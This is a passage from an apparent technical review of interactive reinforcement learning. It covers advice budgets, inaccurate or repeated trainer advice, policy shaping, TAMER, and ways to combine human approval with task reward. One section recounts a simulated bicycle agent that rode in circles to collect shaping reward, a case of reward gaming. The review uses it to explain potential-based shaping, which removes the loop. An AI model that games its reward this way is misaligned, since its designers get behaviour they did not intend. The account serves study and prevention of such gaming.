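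The trainer made no mistakes, and the agent followed every suggestion. Ilhan and colleagues attribute the collapse to the agent's lack of experience with its own policy. A trainer that always takes the shortest path never shows the agent what happens after a wrong turn. If the network overestimates the value of that turn, no record in the replay memory corrects the error, and bootstrapping can spread it to other states. With 50,000 pieces of early advice, the memory contained only the trainer's choices during the first half of training, so the agent had only the second half to discover its errors.

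Here all the records are true but cover too little of the task, unlike in over-training with Chen and Hickey's buttons, where false records outweigh true ones. Carrying out each suggestion protects the agent from invented rewards, but the agent learns nothing from this about actions the trainer never suggests.

The researchers also used simplified versions of five Atari games, each with 1.5 million training steps. They tested the agents every 1,000 steps with advice switched off. The table gives the area under each learning curve in thousands, which is roughly the sum of the test scores.

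| Game | No advice | 50,000 pieces, early | 250,000 pieces, early |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asterix | 11.0 | 24.2 | 18.5 |
| Breakout | 44.5 | 52.5 | 51.0 |
| Freeway | 5.2 | 9.2 | 6.6 |
| Seaquest | 4.3 | 24.8 | 18.0 |
| Space Invaders | 125.1 | 148.6 | 124.1 |

Five times as much advice lowered the total score in every game, but only the Space Invaders total fell to the level of an unaided agent. The final scores changed less, so the extra advice mainly delayed learning. In Seaquest the total fell by about 6,800. By a rough calculation, an agent with the final score of 32 would need 212 tests, or 212,000 steps, to earn that much, and the extra advice had taken up 200,000 steps. The same calculation gives between 190,000 and 350,000 steps in Asterix, Freeway and Space Invaders, but only about 23,000 in Breakout. In four of the five games, the extra advice delayed learning by about as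 long as it lasted, or longer.

Spreading the advice out often avoided this. When agents took advice at a random half of their steps until they had used all 250,000 pieces, the total rose from 18.0 to 34.4 in Seaquest and from 51.0 to 96.0 in Breakout. *Knowledge transfer*, a Washington State University article about the Pac-Man research, warns that an agent with constant advice doesn't learn to outperform its trainer. The Breakout results fit this description. The trainer scored 81, while agents with early advice finished at 60 or 67, depending on the budget, and those with scattered advice at 87 or 100. In Freeway, however, even agents with early advice outscored their trainer.

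On the grid, 5,000 pieces of advice given at random moments helped no more than no advice, because the agent has to follow the trainer for many steps in a row to reach the goal. If the trainer advises on half of all steps, ten advised moves in a row occur only about once in 1,000 tries. The trainer therefore has to give advice in stretches long enough for the agent to discover where the reward is, then leave it enough time to learn from its own choices.

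Ilhan and colleagues addressed this by letting the agent ask for advice. A small network learns to recognise situations in which the agent has already received advice, and the agent asks less often as these become familiar. With the large budget on the grid, this avoided most of the overuse. It also helped when the trainer arrived late, after 25,000 steps. By then, agents that asked only when uncertain or in a new state had settled on a poor policy and ignored the trainer. The agent that kept track of advice separately still asked for it and improved.

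### The best player is not always the best trainer

Torrey and Taylor chose the best-performing agents as trainers. Fachantidis and colleagues tested this choice in Pac-Man with six trainers, five of which used Q-learning with different discount factors. The sixth used R-learning, which has no discount factor and values an action by how far its rewards exceed the agent's long-run average. Each trainer gave 1,000 pieces of advice, one every four steps, to agents with five different discount factors.

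The best player averaged 3,634 points, but the two most helpful trainers averaged only 2,608 and 2,493, and the second of these was the weakest player of all. Both were unusually steady, with a standard deviation of 28% of their average score, compared with 33% for the best player and up to 48% for the others. In a follow-up with 30 trainers that differed only in their experience, steadier trainers again had better students. However, the correlation with unsteadiness was only −0.3, compared with +0.3 for the trainer's average score, and only the first was statistically significant. The study therefore gives a reason to consider steadiness as well as skill, but not instead of it.

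The researchers had expected problems because a trainer's Q-value is correct only if the agent continues to follow the trainer's policy. For example, a trainer may send Pac-Man past two ghosts towards a power pellet because the trainer would then go on to eat both ghosts. An agent that follows this one instruction and then turns round faces the danger without getting the reward. The two most helpful trainers were nevertheless the ones that discounted future rewards least or not at all, although this reasoning suggests that far-sighted trainers should be the most misleading.

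In one pairing, an agent given 1,000 pieces of advice did significantly worse than one given none. The trainer and agent both had a discount factor of 0.2, so the harm could not have come from a difference in how far ahead they looked. The perfect trainer on the grid also held its agents back. Torrey and Taylor's condition, that trainer and agent must differ greatly, therefore seems too narrow. But Fachantidis and colleagues compared 30 pairings, so the single harmful one could be due to chance.

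### What it costs to watch

A budget counts only the suggestions a trainer gives, but to give them at the right moments, the trainer also has to watch the states in which it says nothing. *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (Amir, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) measured how much watching this takes in Pac-Man, using agents that had already practised alone for 100 episodes. Agents trained with mistake correcting scored highest, averaging 3,056 points after 200 episodes with a trainer, against 2,688 with the next best rule. But the trainer had to watch 72,382 states before its budget ran out, compared with at most 6,359 when agents decided for themselves when to ask.

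This matters little for a program, but a person would need about ten hours to watch 72,382 states and 53 minutes to watch 6,359. These times assume half a second per step, as people had in the valley experiment.

Amir and colleagues therefore divided the decision between the agent and the trainer. The agent calls the trainer when its own Q-values suggest that a state is important, and the trainer then checks the state and corrects the agent if necessary. Once the trainer has given advice, it keeps watching until the agent no longer needs help. Agents learned as well as with mistake correcting, and the trainer watched 64,711 states, 11% fewer. That still means nine hours of watching instead of ten, spread over more episodes. The reduction was much larger, about 92,000 states, when the agents had first practised for 300 episodes and could judge importance better.

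Clouse's agents had asked for help when they were uncertain, as measured by a small gap between their Q-values. In Pac-Man, this worked badly with a trainer that corrected only important mistakes. A small gap often means that all the actions are about equally good, so the agent kept asking for help in states where advice would have made little difference. Amir and colleagues expect uncertainty to work better in tasks where the agent can easily undo a mistake.

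Advice especially helped agents with a gap in their experience. Amir and colleagues trained some agents in a version of Pac-Man without power pellets, then moved them to the full game. Agents advised by a trainer improved quickly, but those without one never learned to use the pellets and eat ghosts, because their earlier training had left them with low estimates of the value of doing so.

Reusing advice also reduces the demands on the trainer. In *Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation* (İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2021), the agent uses stored advice to train a separate network to imitate the trainer. It asks the trainer for advice only in situations that this network doesn't recognise. In other situations it follows the network, but only in some episodes and less often as training continues, so that it also practises its own policy. The method did as well as or better than its main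 competitors in five Atari games.

The Frogger experiment by Burn and colleagues is the closest comparison with human trainers. The trainers had a budget of 5,000 actions, as did two of the three programs, which used importance advising and Amir and colleagues' shared method. The third program used mistake correcting with a budget of 3,000 and finished slightly behind importance advising (42.46 against 44.80), so the rules may not rank everywhere as they did in Pac-Man. Most of the human trainers used up their budgets quickly, which amounted to early advising, the rule that did worst with a large budget in Ilhan and colleagues' experiments. This did little harm in Frogger, probably because the agents still had plenty of time to learn alone.

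## Trainers who give wrong or repeated advice

Most of the trainers with an advice budget were programs that had learned the task well. But a person will sometimes give wrong advice, and may repeat the same mistake many times. To measure the effect, researchers build artificial trainers that make mistakes at a set rate. They vary the share of steps on which the trainer gives advice (its frequency) and the share of that advice that is right (its accuracy, often called consistency).

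### How accurate advice has to be

In *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Feedback and Affordances* (Cruz, Magg and colleagues, 2014), a simulated robot had to clean a table. A cup stood on one half, so the robot had to wipe the other half with a sponge, put the sponge away, move the cup and wipe the rest, which took at least 15 actions. The trainer was a program that had already learned the task. Over the first 49 episodes, the advised robot used about 2,613 actions and an unadvised one about 5,450. In both cases, a filter blocked any action that would have made the task impossible, such as wiping the table with the cup.

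In a follow-up, *Training Agents With Interactive Reinforcement Learning and Contextual Affordances*, Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2016) varied how often the trainer gave advice and how often it was right. When all the advice was right, giving it on 30% of steps was enough to shorten the early episodes. They then gave advice on 50% of steps and varied its accuracy between 10% and 90%. When the accuracy was below 50%, the robot learned more slowly than it did alone, although it still learned the task in the end. The filter also applied to the advice, so a wrong suggestion could waste time but could not make an attempt fail.

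Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019) removed this protection in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*. A wrong move could end the episode with a reward of −1. A clean table earned +1, and any other step earned −0.01. The trainer gave advice on a quarter of all steps.

| Accuracy of the advice | Reward compared with learning alone |
| --- | --- |
| 75% | Not significantly better |
| 80% | About the same |
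| 95% | Much better, close to the result with perfect advice |
| 100% | Much better |

The accuracy needed to help the robot rose from about 50% to more than 80%. A short calculation suggests why. If an attempt takes 15 steps and the trainer gives advice on a quarter of them, on average, the chance that the attempt contains no wrong advice is 46% at an accuracy of 80%, and 83% at 95%. Not every wrong move is fatal, but a fatal one wastes all the correct moves before it.

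The learning rule may make wrong advice more harmful. These robots used SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that calculates its target from the action the agent will take next instead of the best one available. Suppose the best next action is worth 0.9 and a wrong one is worth −1. With a reward of −0.01 for the current action and a discount factor of 0.9, the current action's target is −0.01 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.80 if the robot then takes the best action. If the trainer makes it take the wrong one, the target is −0.01 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.91. One wrong suggestion can thus also lower the value of the correct move before it.

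More frequent advice did not make up for wrong advice. At 75% accuracy, the reward fell slightly as the frequency of advice rose from 25% to 100%. Even at 100% accuracy, more frequent advice brought little improvement. The researchers measured the reward while the trainer was still advising, so part of the loss from wrong advice came from the robot carrying it out. The results do not show how much worse the robot would have performed after the trainer left.

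The same study tested a crude defence against wrong advice, in which robots ignored some of the advice at random. When the advice was often wrong, robots that followed only a quarter of it did much better than those that always obeyed. Ignoring advice did little harm when the advice was perfect. Robots that followed a quarter of it still did much better than those learning alone, even though they took advice on only about one step in sixteen.

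Real trainers' mistakes also have a pattern, which a set error rate doesn't capture. Cruz and colleagues compared a trainer that had nearly always used the shorter of two ways to clean the table with one that had practised both. The first had earned a total reward of 333 during its own training and the second −13, yet robots advised by the second learned faster and collected more reward. The first trainer had never visited some of the states, so its advice was poor every time a robot reached one.

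### Where the two warnings come from

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Feedback in a Human-Robot Environment*, Moreira, Rivas and colleagues (2020) warn that an agent given too much advice never gets to know the alternatives. They cite the StarCraft paper by Taylor and colleagues, but the trainers in those duels all had the same budget of 50 pieces of advice, so the results could not show the effect of a larger budget. Ilhan and colleagues provide better evidence, since their agents did worse in Atari games with a larger budget of early advice.

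The second warning is that an agent may do better alone than with inconsistent advice. Moreira and colleagues cite the 2019 table-cleaning study, where advice stopped helping when its accuracy fell to about 80%. This threshold depends on the task, as the earlier figure of 50% shows. A trainer who is right three times out of four might help a robot only if it can recover from its mistakes.

In Moreira and colleagues' experiment, bad advice did little lasting harm. A simulated robot arm had to sort six objects by shape and colour. Before training began, the program filled the replay memory with 1,000 steps. Unaided agents took all of these steps at random, while a trainer chose the last 100 for the other agents. Over 300 episodes, the unaided agents collected an average total reward of 370, compared with 607 for agents with an artificial trainer and 590 for those with human trainers.

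One of the eleven human trainers gave wrong advice at first. That person's agent initially earned less than the others but finished with a total of 561, well above the unaided average. The arm had carried out every wrong suggestion, so the memory contained the real results, and the advice ended before training started.

### Treating advice as evidence

The agents above could not account for the trainer's accuracy. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) proposes a method that does. The trainer labels actions "right" or "wrong", and the method assumes that each label is correct with probability C. These labels are evaluative feedback rather than suggestions, but the same calculation could treat a suggestion to turn left as a "right" label for turning left. Cruz and Moreira use the term "policy shaping" differently, for any system in which the trainer replaces the agent's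 action.

Suppose C is 0.8 and the program initially considers it equally likely that left is the best action or that it isn't. A "right" label has a probability of 0.8 if left is best and 0.2 if it isn't. Each such label therefore multiplies the odds in favour of left by 4, and each "wrong" label divides them by 4. Only the difference between the two counts matters. With D more "right" than "wrong" labels, the probability that left is the best action is

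C^D / (C^D + (1 − C)^D)

Three labels give odds of 64 to 1, or a probability of about 98.5%. Ten give odds of 1,048,576 to 1. If C is 0.5, the labels are no better than coin tosses, and the probability stays at 50% however many there are.

The program then combines the labels with what the agent has learned for itself. Griffith and colleagues used Bayesian Q-learning, which stores a range of plausible values for each Q-value instead of a single number. The program estimates the agent's own probability that each action is best by repeatedly drawing a value for every action and counting how often each action has the highest. It multiplies these probabilities by those from the labels and rescales the results to add up to 1.

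The outcome depends on what a label for one action implies about the others. Griffith and colleagues assume that the trainer considers only one action best, so three "right" labels for turning left also count against going forward and turning right. Turning left therefore gets 64 times the weight of either alternative. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) allows several actions to be good. The same three labels then give turning left a weight of 0.985 and leave each unlabelled action at 0.5. The table shows both calculations for an agent that would otherwise prefer to go forward.

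| Action | Agent's own probability | After three labels for left, one good action | After three labels for left, several good actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward | 60% | 3.0% | 46.5% |
| Left | 30% | 96.5% | 45.8% |
| Right | 10% | 0.5% | 7.7% |

In the last column, "right" labels can never do more than double the weight of an action compared with an unlabelled one.

### Ten labels for one mistake

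Odds of a million to one are justified only if the trainer's errors are independent. If a trainer who knows the answer presses the wrong key one time in five, ten wrong presses in a row would occur about once in ten million tries. Griffith and colleagues assume this kind of error, in which the trainer knows the right action but noise distorts the message. But a trainer who wrongly believes that the car should turn right will press the same key every time. The later presses add no information, and the odds should stay at 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that someone who misjudges an action once may be more likely to misjudge it again.

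Suppose the trainer wrongly approves turning right ten times, and the agent would otherwise turn right on 10% of visits. If the method assumes one good action per state, the agent will now turn right on all but about one in 116,000 visits. In the version that allows several good actions, the probability of turning right would be 18%. If the method assumed one good action but counted the ten labels as one, the probability would be 31%.

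None of these papers discusses over-training, so the comparison with Chen and Hickey's buttons is analysis rather than a reported finding. In their system, repeated false suggestions can raise the average reward in the replay memory. In policy shaping, labels do not change the Q-values, and the agent learns the true reward when it turns right. But each extra label multiplies the odds by four, so a few seconds of key presses can still outweigh a lot of experience.

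How easily the agent recovers depends on how it converts Q-values into probabilities. Cederborg and colleagues made the probability of an action proportional to e^(Q/1.5), so a difference of about 21 points between two actions would cancel million-to-one odds from the labels. Losing their Pac-Man game costs 500 points, so an agent would soon stop following labels that led it into a ghost, but it would keep following them if the wrong route were only five points worse.

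### Tests with inaccurate labels

Griffith and colleagues compared their method with several others in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. One of the others, action biasing, turns each label into a fixed bonus or penalty and adds it to the action's value when the agent chooses. The scores below measure total reward over 300 episodes relative to an unaided agent, so zero means no difference. The paper's table swaps the settings of two cases, so the version here follows the paper's text.

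| Frequency | Accuracy | Policy shaping, Pac-Man | Policy shaping, Frogger | Action biasing, Pac-Man | Action biasing, Frogger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 100% | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| 10% | 100% | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 80% | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 55% | −0.01 | 0.02 | −0.33 | 0.05 |

With nearly random labels, policy shaping did about as well as no advice, while action biasing did worse than no advice in Pac-Man. The best size for a bonus depends on how accurate the labels are. At 55% accuracy, the best bonus was zero, which means ignoring the trainer. Policy shaping adjusts for accuracy through C, the assumed probability that a label is correct. At C = 0.55, ten labels in favor of an action give odds of only about 7 to 1 that the action is right.

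But the program had been told the correct value of C. The researchers also tried wrong values when the true accuracy was 80%. With C set to 0.55, the agent learned barely faster than it did without labels. With C set to 1.0, it learned faster than with the correct value, though Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse policy, especially when labels are rare. Trusting the trainer too much probably worked because the simulated errors were random. If each label is right 80% of the time, the majority of five labels is right 94% of the time, but extra labels wouldn't correct a mistake that the trainer keeps repeating.

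Cederborg and colleagues repeated the test with 26 people, who watched recorded Pac-Man games and marked the moves as correct or bad. The researchers set C to 0.7 and had learning agents use these labels for 1,000 games on each of two boards.

| Source of labels | Average score, first board | Average score, second board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Artificial trainer | 444 | 372 |
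| People | 462 | 413 |

The artificial trainer did worse than the people because it accepted only one winning route, while people approved of several. It marked good moves as wrong if they belonged to another winning route, and would have done so every time.

Human accuracy may not be fixed either, and a single value of C cannot describe a trainer who judges the same action differently as the agent improves. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) describes an experiment in which people trained a virtual dog with pre-programmed behaviour. People tended to approve of the first step of the last episode if the dog had behaved badly earlier, and to disapprove if it had behaved better. The researchers therefore warn against algorithms that assume a person's feedback does not depend on the agent's behaviour so far.

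### Discarding advice after a trial

Another defence is to follow advice only a limited number of times. Krening, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL*, did this with an agent playing a Mario game. Before training, a person linked objects to actions, for example by telling Mario to jump right when he meets a coin. Except when it made its usual random moves, the agent then followed the advice a set number of times, such as 25, for each position of the coin relative to Mario. After that, it ignored the advice and relied on its Q-values, which it had updated from the real results throughout.

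Five people gave advice, and one of the researchers wrote deliberately harmful, or adversarial, advice, such as to stand still while an enemy approaches. The adversarial advice lowered Mario's reward early on, but after 400 rounds of training he fell into 34% of chasms, the same as with no advice. With the best human advice he fell into 16%.

Mediocre advice could be harder to recover from than adversarial advice. Krening and colleagues observed this when a coin was above Mario and to his right. Suppose every untried action starts with an estimate of 0. If adversarial advice earns −5, all the other actions look better and the agent tries them as soon as the trial ends. If mediocre advice earns 3 and the best action would earn 10, the advised action looks better than any untried action, and the agent finds the best one only through a random move. The agents with a poor trainer in StarCraft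 may have settled on dying quickly for a similar reason.

The way the researchers asked for advice also affected its quality. When they asked people to complete a spoken sentence of the form "when Mario encounters an object, he should do this action", almost everyone answered "jump" for almost every object, although jumping on the spot never gets Mario to the end of the level. Answers were more varied when people spoke freely or filled in a form with pictures of the objects and a list of actions. Krening and colleagues attribute the repeated answers to the effort of fitting an answer into a sentence.

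Software can also misinterpret good advice before it reaches the agent. Krening and colleagues used a program that separated advice from warnings with about 85% accuracy. If it mistook "do not walk right into an enemy" for advice, Mario would walk into enemies until the trial ended. In *Interactive Reinforcement Learning through Speech Guidance in a Domestic Scenario*, Cruz, Twiefel and colleagues (2015) found that a table-cleaning robot coped with wrong instructions caused by speech-recognition errors. Because the robot also predicted which actions were possible, it could complete the task in every episode.

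A trainer can instead give less advice over time. In part of a 2016 study, Cruz and colleagues reduced the frequency of advice by 5% after each episode, to imitate a person getting tired. The total amount of advice then cannot exceed what the trainer would have given in 20 episodes at the starting rate. The robot needed more actions for a while as the help declined, but after 25 episodes it was improving through its own experience. Unlike Krening's method, this reduces good and bad advice alike, regardless of how often the agent has tried it.

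### Estimating the trainer's accuracy

Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, extended policy shaping so that the program estimates C during learning. For each action with labels, it starts by assuming that C is 0.5. The labels then carry no weight, and the agent's own experience decides how likely it is that the action is best. The program uses this probability, P, to calculate how many of the labels were probably correct:

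C = [P × "right" labels + (1 − P) × "wrong" labels] / all labels

Suppose a trainer has called an action right eight times and wrong twice. If the agent's experience gives P = 0.9, the new estimate of C is (0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2) / 10 = 0.74. If the experience gives P = 0.1, the estimate is 0.26. The program then recalculates P with the new C, repeats the process, and averages the results over the states the agent visits.

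Yamagata and colleagues tested an agent that estimates each trainer's accuracy. It played Pac-Man with eight artificial trainers whose accuracies ranged from 20% to 90%, and its estimates converged to the true values. It learned faster than an agent without trainers and one that assumed every trainer was 80% accurate. In tests with one trainer at a time, a trainer with 20% accuracy was about as helpful as one with 80%, because the agent learned to reverse the labels. Fixing the assumed accuracy, C, at a wrong value severely reduced performance.

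Reversing a trainer's advice works less well for suggestions than for judgments of an action. If a trainer who is always wrong calls an action "wrong", the action is right. But if the same trainer suggests "left" at a junction with three directions, the agent still has to choose between the other two.

The method could also offer some protection against the ten false labels. If the agent's experience gives the right turn a probability of 10%, the first estimate of the trainer's accuracy there is also 10%, so repeating the mistake makes the trainer look unreliable. This protection depends on the agent having useful experience, and it has none at the start of training, when trainers usually give most of their advice.

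A single average accuracy per trainer can also hide mistakes that occur only in certain situations, like those of the trainer that knew one way to clean the table. Yamagata and colleagues suggest estimating accuracy separately for groups of states. Their method needs a separate count for every state and action, so it does not suit camera images. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz instead use a neural network to generalise from the labels, and treat the true quality of each action as unknown. In simulations, their method matched or outperformed the alternatives on average.

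Adding trainers helps only if they make different mistakes. Yamagata's program multiplies the evidence from all eight trainers as if they were independent, but eight people who share a misconception would produce the same false certainty as one person pressing a key eight times. Language models used as advisers have the same problem. If the judge in *OpenClaw-RL* votes several times on the same response, taking the majority removes occasional mistakes but not one that the model makes every time.

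### Asking only when uncertain

An agent that decides when to ask for advice can prevent a trainer from repeating it. Amir and colleagues' trainers also had far less to watch when the agent decided when to ask. However, some of Ilhan and colleagues' agents stopped asking because they had become confident in a poor policy.

Those trainers knew their tasks well. With an unreliable trainer, asking when uncertain has another drawback, because the agent asks when a wrong answer will influence it most. Suppose C is 0.8 in the policy-shaping formula and the trainer wrongly approves the right turn once. If the agent considers three directions equally likely to be best, this label raises the probability of turning right from 33% to 67%. If the agent had given the right turn a probability of only 1%, the label would raise it to about 4%. However, an agent that asks receives only one answer at a time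 and can test it before asking again.

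## Human signals used as reward and as a guide to action

An agent can add a trainer's approval to its reward, as Thomaz and Breazeal did with their reward slider, or use it to guide its choice of action, as in policy shaping. In the second case, approval works much like a suggestion that the agent carries out. Experiments with TAMER, the system that Li and colleagues later used for Tetris, compared the two methods using the same human judgements.

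### A model of the trainer's approval

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER for trainers who can judge behaviour but may not be able to program. As in Li and colleagues' study, the trainer presses one key to approve and another to disapprove, and the agent takes the action for which its model of the trainer, Ĥ(s, a), predicts the most approval. The agent doesn't add up future approval, because a trainer who approves of a move has presumably already considered where it leads.

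In the valley task with the underpowered car, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge single actions, so the program spread the feedback from each key press over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. If the trainer pressed nothing, the program left the model unchanged, since the trainer might not have been watching.

Nine people trained agents to play Tetris and nineteen trained agents on the car task. By the third game, the Tetris agents cleared about 66 lines on average, while one of the better conventional learners needed 120 games to reach 50. But other programs cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. On the car task, the TAMER agents did better than a well-tuned SARSA agent for the first five episodes and about equally well after that. Agents trained on human approval learned quickly at first but reached a limited final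 level, so Knox and Stone looked for ways to combine human approval with the task's own reward.

### Three ways to combine approval with reward

In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010), they took two finished models from the nineteen valley trainers, one from a trainer with average results and one from the best. They then trained SARSA agents with the help of these models, trying eight methods of combination. Three of them matter most here, and in each a weight β sets the model's influence:

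- Reward shaping adds the prediction to the reward: R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + β Ĥ(s, a).
- Action biasing adds it only when the agent chooses, so the agent takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) + β Ĥ(s, a).
- Control sharing lets the model choose its favourite action with probability β (or 1, if β is larger). Otherwise the agent chooses as usual.

Suppose the agent's Q-values at the junction are 4 for forward, 2 for left and 1 for right, the model predicts −1 for forward, 1 for left and 0 for right, and β is 2. With action biasing, the totals are 2, 4 and 1, so the car turns left at once. With reward shaping, the Q-values are still 4, 2 and 1, so the car drives forward and receives 2 points less than usual. It learns of the bonus for turning left only when it happens to turn left.

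The methods also differ in what the agent learns from the left turn. If the turn earns a reward of 1 and leads to a street worth 10, action biasing leaves the target at 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Reward shaping raises the reward to 3 and the target to 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12, and bootstrapping then raises the values of the roads that lead to the junction.

In the 2010 experiments, β fell by 2% after each episode, which halves it after 34 episodes. Over 500 episodes, action biasing earned the most reward with both trainers' models, followed by control sharing. Only these two methods earned more than an agent that followed the best trainer's model. Reward shaping also did well, improving on SARSA alone whether the agent's starting estimates were high or low. Most of the methods worked better with low starting estimates, as Torrey and Taylor found with advice.

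Most of the methods that outperformed SARSA at the end of 500 episodes also outperformed a SARSA agent trained for 1,000, so the benefit was more than a faster start.

### Why the action-side methods went further

In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) repeated the valley experiment and added cart-pole, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. They tested the four most successful methods. The fourth, Q augmentation, adds the prediction to the Q-value both when the agent chooses an action and when it updates its estimates. To succeed fully, a method had to beat both SARSA alone and the trainer's model alone, in total reward and in final performance.

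| Method | What the prediction changes | Valley | Cart-pole |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action biasing | The choice | Full success | Full success |
| Control sharing | The choice | Full success | Full success |
| Q augmentation | The choice and the update | Beat SARSA on both measures, but the model only in final performance | Full success, but significantly behind the first two |
| Reward shaping | The reward | Beat SARSA on both measures, but the model only in final performance | No significant difference from SARSA |

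The results in the table use the best value of β for each method, which a designer would not know in advance. Knox and Stone therefore also compared how the methods performed at their worst values, how wide the range of helpful values was, and whether the same values worked in both tasks. Action biasing and control sharing again performed best, and neither was clearly better than the other.

They concluded that a method works better the more directly it affects the choice of action, and worse the more it affects the update. Designers usually add reward to guide exploration, but added reward guides it only indirectly. The two methods that influence the choice of action guide exploration directly and let the agent learn accurate values from its own experience.

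This is good evidence for using a competent trainer's judgements to guide actions. It is weaker evidence about bad trainers, because one valley model came from an average trainer, the other from the best of nineteen, and the cart-pole model from one of the researchers. The program also inferred the best action from the trainers' approval instead of having them name it, so errors in the model could add to errors in the judgements.

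### Influence that fades without recent training

In those experiments, the human training ended before reinforcement learning began, so it made sense to reduce the weight β after every episode. A different rule is needed when the trainer can step in at any time. If β has fallen close to zero by episode 100, new feedback will have almost no effect. If β rises for all situations whenever the trainer returns, old judgements about other situations regain their influence too.

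Knox and Stone's solution was to record how recently the trainer had taught the agent in each region of the state space. The program covers the space with overlapping patches, called features, and gives each one a trace between 0 and 1. While the trainer is teaching, the traces of the active features rise by up to 0.2 per step, to a maximum of 1. When no training takes place, all traces shrink by a constant factor at every step. The weight in the current state is then

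β = c × (e · f) / (sum of f)

Here f lists how strongly each feature is active, e lists the traces, and c is the maximum weight. The dot means multiplying each activity by its trace and adding the results. Suppose two features are active, at 1.0 and 0.5, with traces of 0.8 and 0.2. The weighted average of the traces is (0.8 + 0.1) / 1.5 = 0.6. For control sharing in cart-pole, c was 1, so in this example the model would choose the action on 60% of steps. In a region without recent training, the average would be near zero and the agent would follow its own Q-values.

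Action biasing is a gentle push only if its weight, c, is small compared with the Q-values. In the valley task, c was 100 and the model's predictions usually lay between −2 and 2, so the bias could favour one action over another by up to 400 points. The Q-values started at around −120, so in a fully trained region the bias could largely determine the agent's actions.

One of the researchers trained agents either from the start or after they had learned alone for 20 to 25 episodes. A session took about 8 minutes in the valley and 15 in cart-pole. Both methods did better than SARSA in both tasks, and even the condition closest to SARSA earned almost twice its reward. Agents trained from the start earned more reward over the whole run. However, over the same number of episodes after human training began, agents that had first learned alone did better in three of four comparisons and about equally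 well in the fourth. Three runs per condition were too few to establish statistical significance.

The traces measure only how recent the training is, not whether it was right. They limit the effect of repetition, because β can't rise above c however long the trainer continues. But the program treats several quick key presses as stronger feedback, so repeated presses can still increase the prediction that β multiplies.

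### The bicycle that rode in circles

Added reward can guide exploration poorly, and it can also change which policy is best. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and collected the reward on the part of each lap that approached the goal.

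Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, simplify the problem to a ride along a short road. The bicycle starts at A and can travel through B, C and D to the goal, or turn back at any point. Each step loses 1 point, except the last, which reaches the goal and earns 100. The designer then adds 3 points for each step forward between A and D. Riding from A to B and back now earns (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1 point instead of losing 2.

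| Route | Original reward | With the bonus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 |
| One lap between A and B, then the goal | 95 | 107 |
| A hundred laps, then the goal | −103 | 206 |

Without discounting, another lap is always better than going to the goal, so an agent that circles endlessly correctly maximizes the reward it receives. Whether discounting prevents this depends on the discount factor. With a factor of 0.99, endless circling is worth about 51 and the direct route about 103. With 0.999, circling is worth about 501 and the direct route about 106.

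A trainer can create the same loop by approving every step towards the goal and staying silent when the agent turns back. A suggestion that affects only the choice of action can't do this, because the agent gets no reward for following it. A trainer may lead the bicycle round in circles, but the agent still loses 2 points on each lap, and the Q-values will reflect that loss.

### Potentials that cancel the bonus

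Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, solved this by paying the agent for changes in its position instead of for individual moves. The designer gives each state s a score, called its potential and written Φ(s) (phi). The extra reward for moving from s to the next state s′ is

F = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Klassen gives A, B, C and D potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and gives the goal a potential of 9. Without discounting, a step from A to B earns a bonus of 3, but the step back loses 3. A lap therefore loses 2 points overall, as in the original task. The potentials add a total of 9 points to every route from A to the goal, however many laps it includes, so the ranking of the routes doesn't change.

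With a discount factor of 0.9, the step from A to B earns 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7 and the step back earns 0 − 3 = −3. The second reward comes one step later and counts as 0.9 × −3 = −2.7, so the lap again adds nothing. A lap that starts at B adds −3 + 0.9 × 2.7 = −0.57. This remainder comes from discounting. After n steps, the discounted bonuses always add up to

γⁿ Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

As the route gets longer, the first term shrinks towards zero, leaving only −Φ(first state). The agent's choices from that state can't affect this amount, so the extra reward lowers the Q-values of all actions in a state equally, and the best action remains the best.

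Ng and colleagues also proved that this form is necessary. Any other kind of extra reward will lead the agent to learn a worse policy in some tasks, so a designer who uses one must know more about the task. But the guarantee covers only which policy is best, not how quickly the agent finds it. If a designer gives a dead end a high potential, the agent may spend a long time there before it learns to avoid it.

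One of the eight methods Knox and Stone studied in 2010 was potential-based. It used the model's highest prediction in each state as the potential, and it influenced learning less than any of the others. Knox and Stone suggest that people's approval mostly shows which action is better in a given state and gives little information about whether the state itself is good.

### From states to actions

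Most advice concerns actions, so a potential for states alone can't express it well. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan addressed this in 2003 with a potential for each action in each state:

F = γ Φ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

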